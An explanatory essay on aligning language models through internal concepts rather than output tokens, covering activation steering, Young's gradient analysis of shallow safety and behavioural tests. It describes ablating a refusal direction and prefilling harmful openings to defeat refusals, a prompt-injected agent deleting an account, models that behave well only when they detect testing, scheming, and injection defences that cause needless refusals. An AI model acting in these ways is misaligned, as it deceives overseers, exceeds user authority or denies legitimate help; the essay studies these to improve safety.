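# Aligning language models at the level of concepts rather than tokens

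## Tokens, activations and concepts: what a reader needs first

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline requests that would help someone do harm. In this further training, they mostly judge the model by what it writes. Some researchers think that is too shallow a target for safety, because a model can learn which wordings to produce without tying its behaviour to the ideas behind them, such as harm or honesty. They would rather act on the model's internal representations of those ideas. Concept-level alignment is any attempt to make safe behaviour depend on these representations rather than on particular wordings.

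### From tokens to a prediction

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. It stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and these lists are the starting point when a text comes in. The text then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model holds one list of numbers, the activation, and each layer changes the activation by adding to it:

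x(after layer) = x(before layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update carries information from earlier positions in the text. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) gives the example of "bank", where the nearby word "river" distinguishes a river bank from a financial one. The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of memory, in which many stored patterns each add their own list of numbers, weighted by how well they match the activation.

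After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

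Activations in intermediate layers can hold information that the model's output step cannot yet decode. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) trained a separate linear map for each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the first layer's map ranked the model's eventual choice first about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The model's output step, when applied directly to each layer's activations, recovered almost nothing until the late layers. Finding out what an activation contains therefore requires tools beyond the model's output.

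### Training on output text

Three methods dominate the training that follows the first pass over raw text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts q with good responses y and train the model to imitate the responses. If π(y | q) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt q, the loss is

−log π(y | q)

which is a sum over the tokens of the response. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, note that developers usually count only the response tokens and treat the prompt as context.

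Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one that people preferred (y⁺) and one that they liked less (y⁻). The common version, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen reference copy, π₀, and minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | q) / π₀(y⁺ | q)] − β log[π(y⁻ | q) / π₀(y⁻ | q)] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference, rises more than the other response's.

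In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and a reward function r(q, y) scores them. The reward may come from a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model trained to predict human rankings. Training maximises the average reward, usually minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this penalty as β times the divergence between the two models' output distributions. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the responses with reward 1 get an advantage of +1 and those with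 reward 0 get −1.

All of this is output-level training, meaning that the loss or reward depends only on the text the model produces and the probabilities it assigns to text. Reasoning a model writes before its answer is also text, so a reward on that reasoning is output-level too. Activations change during such training because the error signal passes back through every layer, but none of the formulas specifies how they should change. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the training responses get the same supervised loss, even if their internal computations differ.

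### Concepts and the linear representation hypothesis

A concept is a property of meaning, such as harmfulness, that a model can represent across many wordings. "How do I poison my neighbour?" and "What could I slip into next door's tea so they never wake up?" share few words but have the same harmful purpose. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, although it contains a violent verb.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept more strictly, as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. The language of a sentence fits this definition well, since a sentence can go from French to English and keep its meaning. Harmfulness fits less well, because turning a harmless request into a harmful one nearly always changes its subject too. That makes it hard to collect examples that differ only in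 harmfulness.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which takes a network apart to work out what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a human concept and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. Most work on concept-level alignment starts with the human concept, so it can miss distinctions that the model uses but that have no human name. The paper also explains that a single neuron, one of the network's individual units, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the network's activations instead.

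The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that a model encodes high-level concepts as directions in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the numbers in an activation. In the version given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept present in the input has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of these vectors. The idea goes back to earlier systems that gave each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gave a result close to "Paris". Such analogies did not work consistently, even in those systems. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

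The linear representation hypothesis is still a hypothesis, and its strong form, that models represent every feature they use as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. By the end of 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that used the phrase, many of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a method. They conclude that whether a feature is a direction can be answered only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

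How accurately a feature can be read from a model's activations can depend heavily on how researchers define it. In one study, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello. Classifiers used to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers used the same activations to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone", which the researchers had not first thought of doing.

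A model may also need to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Under the usual account, called superposition, it represents them along overlapping directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features that fit can be exponential in the number of neurons. How much real models use superposition is unsettled. The blog post *Three Ideas and a Black Box* (Henry, 2026) describes an informal challenge from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, whose preliminary count found that about 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B each have one main function.

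### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates. Two are enough to show the arithmetic, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose three harmful requests produce the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), and three harmless ones produce (0, −1), (1, −3) and (2, −2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the concept direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

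The score of an activation x is its dot product with d, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A new request with x = (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The harmful average scores 4 and the harmless average scores −1, so the midpoint is 1.5 and the new request falls just on the harmful side. A classifier that uses this score is a simple probe, meaning a small classifier that detects a concept from activations.

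Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation x, giving x + a·d, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Ablation removes the part of x that lies along d, giving x − (x·d)d.

| Activation | Coordinates | Score on d |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Average harmless request | (1, −2) | −1 |
| New request x | (2, 1) | 2 |
| x steered with a = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
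| x steered with a = −3 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
| x after ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes however much of d each activation contains. Ablation sets the score to zero, which in this example is much closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one, so the request looks harmless rather than neutral. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the same subtraction on real harmful and harmless instructions yields a direction whose removal stops some models from refusing.

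The direction depends on which harmless requests the harmful ones are compared with. If we keep the harmful requests but use a different harmless set whose average is (1, 2), the difference becomes (3, 0) and the direction (1, 0). The new request still scores 2, but the halfway mark is now 2.5, so the same activation counts as harmless. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate this with film reviews. "This film is wonderful" can be compared with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours", and each contrast defines a different direction. They also found that a single difference of averages misses part of the variation. In five models, a richer set of directions captured 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more of a held-out contrast at the final layer than the single direction did. Their concepts were sentiment,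 political stance and depression, so the gap may differ for harmfulness.

When concepts overlap, steering along one can also change another unintentionally. Suppose the direction (0, 1) represents medical content. The new request scores 1 on it, and steering with a = −3 along the harm direction lowers that score to −1.4.

Practical details can also distort the score. Henry reads activations at the last token of each passage, while Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues average over all tokens. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) recomputes the direction without the text being scored, because a text used to define the direction gets an inflated score even when the activations are random. Park and colleagues object more fundamentally to the dot product itself. If you stretch and skew the final activation space and adjust the output matrix to compensate,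 every prediction of the model stays the same, but the angles between concepts change. Training on predictions therefore does not establish the ordinary dot product as the right measure of similarity.

Researchers who do not want to name the concept in advance often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each activation with a few features out of many. Its loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from those features and the use of too many features at once. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Finding a concept with a probe or a sparse autoencoder does not by itself show that the model uses that concept.

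### Four senses of concept-level alignment

At least four different procedures fit the definition of concept-level alignment, and writers do not always say which one they mean.

Developers can add a representation loss, a training term computed from activations instead of output text. If they want the model to represent the request above as harmful, they might penalise (x·d − 4)². This penalty starts at 4 and falls to zero when the request's score equals the average for harmful requests.

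Developers can instead keep an ordinary loss on text and edit the activations during training. For example, if they ablate the component along d at some layer, fine-tuning cannot use that component to lower the loss. They remove the edit when training ends.

Another method uses activations to compute the reward. The model writes responses as in normal reinforcement learning, but a probe supplies some or all of the reward r. For example, r might be a helpfulness score minus x·d.

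The remaining approach changes the training text or the architecture so that the model learns the concept itself. Developers might train on documents that explain what harm is and why to avoid it, or build a network with dedicated units for named concepts. Training on explanatory documents still uses −log π(y | q) or something close to it, so it is strictly output-level training. It belongs under this approach only if the model learns the concept from such text, which needs separate evidence.

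These procedures can succeed or fail independently. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, so that a linear map can read the feature from activations, and using it, so that the model's later computation relies on it. A representation loss can fall to zero while later layers make no use of d. An edit during fine-tuning can miss its target if another direction also carries the same information. When a probe is the grader, training favours anything that lowers x·d, and moving the activations off d does that as effectively as better behaviour would. A model trained on many texts about harm may describe it accurately and still act as before. But explanatory text could work even in a model that has no linear direction for harm, where a loss or reward built on d would have no direction to target.

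## The theoretical case for training on concepts, and its weak points

The case for concept-level alignment starts from what output-level training leaves open. In numbered form it runs:

1. Output-level training settles what a model writes on the training examples.
2. Many different internal processes would write the same text on those examples.
3. Some of these processes fail on new wordings, or produce good behaviour for bad reasons.
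4. So training should constrain the process as well as the text.

### Testing the premises

Output-level training changes what happens inside a model but doesn't specify how. A developer who trains a model to refuse a request for poison gets some internal change that makes refusal more likely, and has to find out afterwards what it was. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) says that such methods improve outputs but leave a system's internal logic untouched, which is wrong if taken literally.

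It is hard to dispute that different internal processes can produce the same outputs. Zare (2026) makes this point in general terms in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a worked example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond, and one part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Developers add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on cases that people can judge. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reads the answer off the predictor's internal state. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters agree on the training cases, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, because the direct translator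 reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result about testing. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a test if they give every possible test result the same probability. When a model can pick up cues that it is being tested, a pass shows only that it is one of the models that comply under test conditions. Santos-Grueiro also built such a model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt signalled the evaluation implicitly. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because this one was deliberately trained to have split behaviour.

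The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, because it concerns which processes training actually picks. There is direct evidence that training can pick processes that respond to wording. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The defences train a model to tell attacks from benign prompts. The trained models had evidently learned what attacks look like, since a single token associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and benign tasks on unfamiliar topics lost up to 40% accuracy.

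The argument about bad motives is mostly conditional. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training and tests as part of a plan to gain power. If a model were scheming, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of anything, but this does not establish how likely scheming is.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because developers could instead add training examples on which the bad processes give wrong answers. Constraining the process is also hard. Christiano and colleagues think that information beyond behaviour is probably necessary, and they try several ways of using it. One is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That works only while the predictor's model of the world is small,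 because translation gets more complicated as the model grows and simulating a person does not. Penalising computation time has a similar problem if human-style reasoning takes little computation on the training cases. A constraint has to pick out the right property of the process, and measuring that property on finitely many examples also leaves many processes possible.

### Young's gradient analysis

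Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers what looks like a stronger reason to distrust output-level training: under common objectives, the safety signal may not even reach most of the response. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The analysis takes one fixed prompt and a function Harm(y) that gives each complete response y a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises

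λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average harm of responses that the model π itself generates, and λ sets the weight on harm. The second term is the usual penalty for diverging from a reference model, here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and the base model π₀.

Next, Young tracks how harmful a response is likely to be while the model is still writing it. After t tokens the conditional expected harm is

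h_t = E[Harm(y) | y₁, …, y_t]

which averages over all the ways the model might finish from there. Before the first token, h₀ is simply the average harm. After the last one, h_t equals the harm of the finished response. Each token changes the forecast by

Δ_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

Given the text so far, this change averages zero over the possible next tokens, because h_(t−1) already includes everything predictable about what comes next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. It follows that changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Young defines the harm information at position t as

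I_t = E[Δ_t²]

and the sum of I_t over all positions is the total variance of harm. A position has high harm information if the choice of token there makes a large difference to how harmful the response turns out.

The gradient of expected harm, which tells training how to adjust the parameters, then takes the form

∇E[Harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1)) ) ]

The second term in the covariance, known as the score function, is the parameter change that would make token y_t more likely. The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position t, with the earlier text held fixed. If some tokens lead to more expected harm than others, training makes them less likely. The covariance is zero if all the tokens lead to the same expected harm.

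Young derives the formula from the standard identity that the gradient equals the average of Harm(y) times the gradient of log π(y). Harm(y) is h₀ plus all the changes Δ_s, and log π(y) is a sum over tokens, so multiplying them out pairs every change with every token. Nearly all these pairs average to zero. A change before position t is already fixed when the model picks y_t, so the pair averages to zero because the score function does. A change after position t averages to zero whatever y_t was. This leaves only each token paired with its own change in expected harm.

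The zero-gradient theorem follows. Suppose the first k tokens determine how harmful the finished response is, which is equivalent to I_t = 0 at every later position. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. Past it, h_t doesn't depend on the choice of token, so those positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. When I_t is small but not zero, the contribution is also small, because its squared size is at most I_t times a bound on how sensitive the token probabilities are to the parameters.

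### A two-token example

In a simple example, a model answers a harmful request with two tokens. The first token either refuses or complies, each with probability 0.5. A refusal has harm 0.

If the outcome depends only on whether the model complies, h₀ is 0.5 and the first token moves the forecast by 0.5, to either 0 or 1, so I₁ = 0.25. The second token doesn't change the forecast, so I₂ = 0.

If the second token prevents harm in 20% of compliant answers, for instance by ending the answer early, then compliance leads to harm 80% of the time and h₀ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The first token moves the forecast by 0.4, to either 0 or 0.8, so I₁ = 0.4² = 0.16. After compliance, the second token raises the forecast by 0.2 with probability 0.8 or lowers it by 0.8 with probability 0.2, for a mean squared change of 0.16. The second token changes the forecast only when the model has complied, which happens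 half the time, so I₂ = 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08.

| | h₀ | h₁ after refusing | h₁ after complying | I₁ | I₂ | Variance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance settles harm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second token rescues 20% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The gradients follow the same pattern. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of complying and another sets the log-odds of a rescue. When a rescue is possible, expected harm rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 with the first parameter and falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 with the second. If compliance alone determines harm, expected harm rises at a rate of 0.25 with the first parameter and doesn't change with the second.

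Successful training also weakens the signal for rescues. Once the model complies only 1% of the time, the second rate drops from 0.08 to 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0016, because the model hardly ever generates the compliant answers from which it could learn to recover. An attacker who supplies the compliant first token, which is called prefilling, puts the model in a position it has had little training to recover from.

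The example also shows a weakness in the theorem. When the second token gets exactly zero gradient, no choice of that token would reduce harm, so a gradient there would be useless anyway. The worrying case is when recovery is possible but rare. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a real model that has begun to comply can nearly always still change course, and a sensible harm score would reflect that. The bound for small I_t therefore matters more for actual refusals than the theorem about zero.

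### Shallow in position, shallow in concept

Measurements show that safety training changes a model's output mostly in the first few tokens of a response, and Young's result is one explanation. It fits reinforcement learning best, since the objective averages over the model's own responses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues propose a different cause for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). Once a response has begun "Sorry, I cannot", even the base model gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is at most C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the parameters affect the scores before softmax. With ε = 0.02, that is 0.2C. But the probabilities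 measured in two Llama models were nearer 0.5, where the bound is C and doesn't show that the gradient is small. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption that later tokens have high probability.

Young's account also predicts that the training signal will move if the decision moves. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to write an assessment of the conversation before committing to answer or refuse. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and faded afterwards.

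Whether safety training affects only the first few tokens of a response is a separate question from whether it teaches the model a concept of harm. Before a model writes its first token, it has processed the whole prompt through every layer, and the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" can depend on anything it computed along the way. The gradient from that one token passes back through all of this computation. Training could strengthen a rich representation of harm or attach refusal to the word "bomb", and the formula for the gradient would be the same. A model that starts a harmful answer and switches to refusing after 200 tokens might also be reacting to a keyword.

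Shared parameters also complicate the claim that training leaves late positions unchanged. In an appendix, Young shows that training at early positions shifts the output at later ones, and proves that past the harm horizon this shift is uncorrelated with expected harm. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because past the horizon nothing a token does can correlate with harm. Young also draws a testable prediction from the analysis, which is that an aligned model should differ from its base model late in a response but be no more likely than the base model to recover from a harmful opening.

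Young's remedy is itself output-level training. It adds a penalty whenever the model, given a harmful partial response, fails to produce a "recovery token" such as "Sorry". Past the horizon, a penalty of strength β changes the probability of recovering from p to

σ( log[p / (1 − p)] + β )

With p = 0.01 and β = 5, recovery rises from 1% to 60%. This method extends safety deeper into the response by rewarding particular words, without training on concepts. Young acknowledges that harm is a property of meaning while the theory works with tokens, and that a theory at the level of meaning has yet to be developed. Young's analysis is good evidence that common objectives neglect late tokens, but it does not independently support moving from training outputs to training concepts.

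### Two proposals for using concepts

Wentworth (2022) gives the boldest version of the conclusion in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the AI's internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, then find its internal search process and set the concept as the search's goal. This requires two assumptions. The first is that the AI forms such a concept, which draws on the natural abstraction hypothesis. The forum topic page *natural abstraction* describes this hypothesis as the view that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, and that people typically use these concepts too. The second assumption is that the AI develops a general-purpose internal search, a process that takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it.

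If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, which is the risk that a system ends up pursuing something other than the objective its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose the objective well. Wentworth expects other difficulties. The target may not be a single concept, so developers might have to build it from several of the AI's concepts. They would probably need to retarget repeatedly during training, before the search has fully formed. He thinks "user intention" is more likely than "human values" to be expressible in the AI's concepts. He also considers the scheme not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

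For language models, the search assumption seems to me the harder of the two to check. The forward pass described earlier has no separate part for storing a goal, so whether training creates one has to be tested. Finding a concept of user intention in a model would not settle the question, because the model could use that concept only to predict text.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) sets out the company's more modest plan to choose what a model learns from each training example. For instance, ordinary training on many texts containing basic arithmetic in pirate-speak makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire takes the gradient at each activation, computes its inner product with the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature, and multiplies the result by the feature's activation. A feature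 with activation 2 and inner product 0.3 scores 0.6 at that token. Averaging these scores over the text gives a list of the features that training would affect. In the pirate example, the list also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

A developer could then have the model learn the arithmetic without the pirate concept. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, according to Goodfire, because the model finds another way to express any concept the data pushes it towards. The company therefore tries to avoid "fighting backprop", or blocking what the model would learn from the data, and it reports that some other algorithms do work. Its current techniques shape fairly simple behaviours. They depend on labels for features whose meaning may drift during training, and on linear decompositions that miss curved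 structure in the activations. Some researchers worry that training with interpretability tools makes the tools unreliable for testing models. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing, but concedes that tools built on a shared assumption may fail together.

### Whether the model's concepts match ours

Both proposals require matching something in the model to something people care about. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

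Some mismatches between a person's concepts and an AI's are mild. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI stores what is at each point in space. A short program could translate one into the other. The mismatch in the Othello study, where "my stone" worked better than "black stone", was also mild. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal terms are not tidy abstractions at any level. They were very unsure how much this matters, and estimated that ontology identification makes up between 5% and 50% of the remaining difficulty of their problem.

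The human simulator has a close counterpart in work on concept directions. A harm direction computed from examples that people labelled might track harm, or it might track what a human labeller would call harmful. The two agree on every correctly labelled example but differ when people fail to notice a harm. So the underdetermination that motivates training on concepts also arises in choosing the concept.

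If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the mismatch should usually be mild. Current language models are a weak test of the hypothesis because they learn from text that people wrote, so we should expect some agreement with human concepts even if it is false. That agreement may not extend to subjects where a model knows more than any person does.

### Knowing a concept and caring about it

Even a perfect match between a model's concepts and ours would not make the model safe, because having a concept doesn't determine how the model uses it. A model needs an accurate concept of harm both to write a convincing villain and to plan to hurt somebody. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the predictor has the information that someone tampered with the camera, but the system still chooses plans by how the video looks. Wentworth's scheme allows for this difference by making finding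 the concept and aiming the search at it separate steps.

Zare applies four conditions, proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein, for treating an internal state as a genuine representation: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Experiments that change behaviour by altering a representation in the model's activations are good evidence of use, but they do not establish that the model uses the concept in the way we would want. A harm concept could meet all four conditions in a model that seeks out harm. Zare distinguishes having the structure that makes stable dispositions possible from having good dispositions, and an AI could have that structure while organising itself around indefensible ends.

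Even when training with a representation loss succeeds, something else has to connect recognising a harmful request with refusing it, usually output-level training.

### Whether behavioural methods are enough

Carlsmith makes a strong case for studying and shaping behaviour alone. People already decide whom to trust almost entirely from behaviour, and with far less data than AI developers could collect. A developer can test a model on a huge range of safe inputs, vary one detail at a time, repeat the tests after every change in training, and have other AIs do most of the work. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to come to trust a roughly human-level AI more than we would trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world.

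Such methods can still work in new situations. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, but cannot test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. They can leave fans of other teams out of training, check that the AI doesn't press the button with them, and reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans. Similarly, varied training text may teach a model to handle new wordings without anyone examining its internals.

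Behavioural testing is less useful when the tests themselves would be unsafe. Developers cannot give a powerful AI a real opportunity to seize control just to see what it does, and a capable AI may recognise a fake one. A scheming AI would behave well in every safe test. Carlsmith doubts that behavioural methods alone can rule out scheming in advanced systems. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable here, but Carlsmith warns that exhaustive interpretability may be too hard in practice and that superhuman systems may use concepts people cannot understand. Concept-level methods have to outperform better data on problems of wording. They have fewer alternatives to compete with on hidden motives, though the evidence that they are needed there is also weaker.

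### Information missing from the input

Li and Zhao raise an objection that would apply even to a model with excellent concepts and good motives. They distinguish content harm, which is a property of the text a model writes, from action harm, which depends on what the user authorised. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asked for them, but the same command to delete an account may be routine if the user authorised it and disastrous if not. An action is over-privileged when it exercises authority the user did not grant.

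The argument leads to two claims that evidence could refute. The first is that safety training can make a model less safe than it was before. The second is that no objective defined on inputs and outputs can teach safe action when intent and authority are absent from the input. Training on activations would have the same limitation as the second claim describes, because a model computes its activations from its input. If two situations present identical text, every probe gives identical readings, so a concept direction cannot recover a permission missing from the text.

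Their leading example supports the first claim better than the second. An agent retrieved a document containing a request to demonstrate account deletion by removing a particular user "as part of QA testing". The undefended base model refused, while a model trained to resist injections carried out the deletion, and did so in 78% of such attacks. But since the base model refused, the text must have contained enough to justify refusing. The defended model seems to have lost a judgement it could have kept and followed the wording rather than the meaning, which is the kind of failure concept-level alignment is meant to fix.

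The missing-information objection holds better for ordinary requests without an attacker. Li and Zhao report that models without any defence training often picked a tool with wider powers than the task needed, and stayed within the least necessary authority throughout on under 15% of requests. Their remedy is a check outside the model that stores the granted permissions and compares each proposed action with them. Developers could also write the permissions into the prompt. The model would then have the information, and the question would again be whether it represents and respects the concept "beyond what the user allowed".

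## Behavioural tests: does safety follow meaning or wording?

If a model refuses a request because the request is harmful, it should also refuse the same request in another language, and it should be able to stop partway through a harmful answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by keeping the meaning fixed, changing the form, and counting how often the behaviour changes.

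### The first few tokens

The best-known result of this kind concerns the opening of a model's response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. These models are now several generations old, but later work still builds on the comparison.

They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer, and fed the same text to both versions. At each position in the answer they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

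KL = Σ_v π_aligned(v) · log[ π_aligned(v) / π_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only two tokens. If the aligned model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be 1.76. If the aligned model gave them 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model gave them 0.4 and 0.6, it would be 0.02.

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

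They then tested how much of a model's safety those openings could explain. The Llama base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. This fits Lyu and colleagues' point that a base model will readily finish a refusal once it has begun.

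Conversely, the safety-trained Llama model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given 40. The request was as harmful as before, so these models' safety did not follow its meaning throughout a response.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on recoveries. Each of 256 training examples paired a harmful instruction x with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half of the time the model learned to refuse straight away. Otherwise it saw the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k between 1 and 100, and learned to refuse from there. The loss was

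0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y | q)]

where the second term keeps the model's original answers y to harmless instructions q. After this training, attack success with five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped less against one automated attack, whose success rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

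A second experiment protected the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by

w = 2σ( −β · log[ π(token) / π_aligned(token) ] )

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Once a token is 2.7 times as likely, w is 0.24 if β = 2 but still 0.95 if β = 0.1. They used β = 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the protected opening, it reached only 4.6%.

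### Repairing the later tokens

According to Young's theorem, described in the previous section, the pattern arises from where in a response harm is decided. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead attribute it to incomplete learning. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence all later tokens, so training ends before the later positions have changed enough.

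Bach and colleagues look for the unfinished positions by finding "base-favored tokens", which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does. This is a weak indicator because each model's probabilities add up to one, so such tokens exist wherever the two models differ. In harmful contexts, their number fell from about 45 at the start of a response to 35 later, and the most frequent ones were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison was also between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base model of a different release, Llama 3.1, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

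Their repair is better evidence than their diagnosis. They train a copy of the aligned model to imitate a "teacher" whose score for each token is

1.2 × (aligned model's score) − 0.2 × (base model's score)

If the aligned model scores a token at 2 and the base model scores it at 3, the teacher's score is 1.8. The teacher exaggerates the difference between the aligned and base models. A second term in the loss penalises large scores, in harmful contexts, for the 100 tokens the base model favours most. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers when an attacker supplied the opening.

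| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
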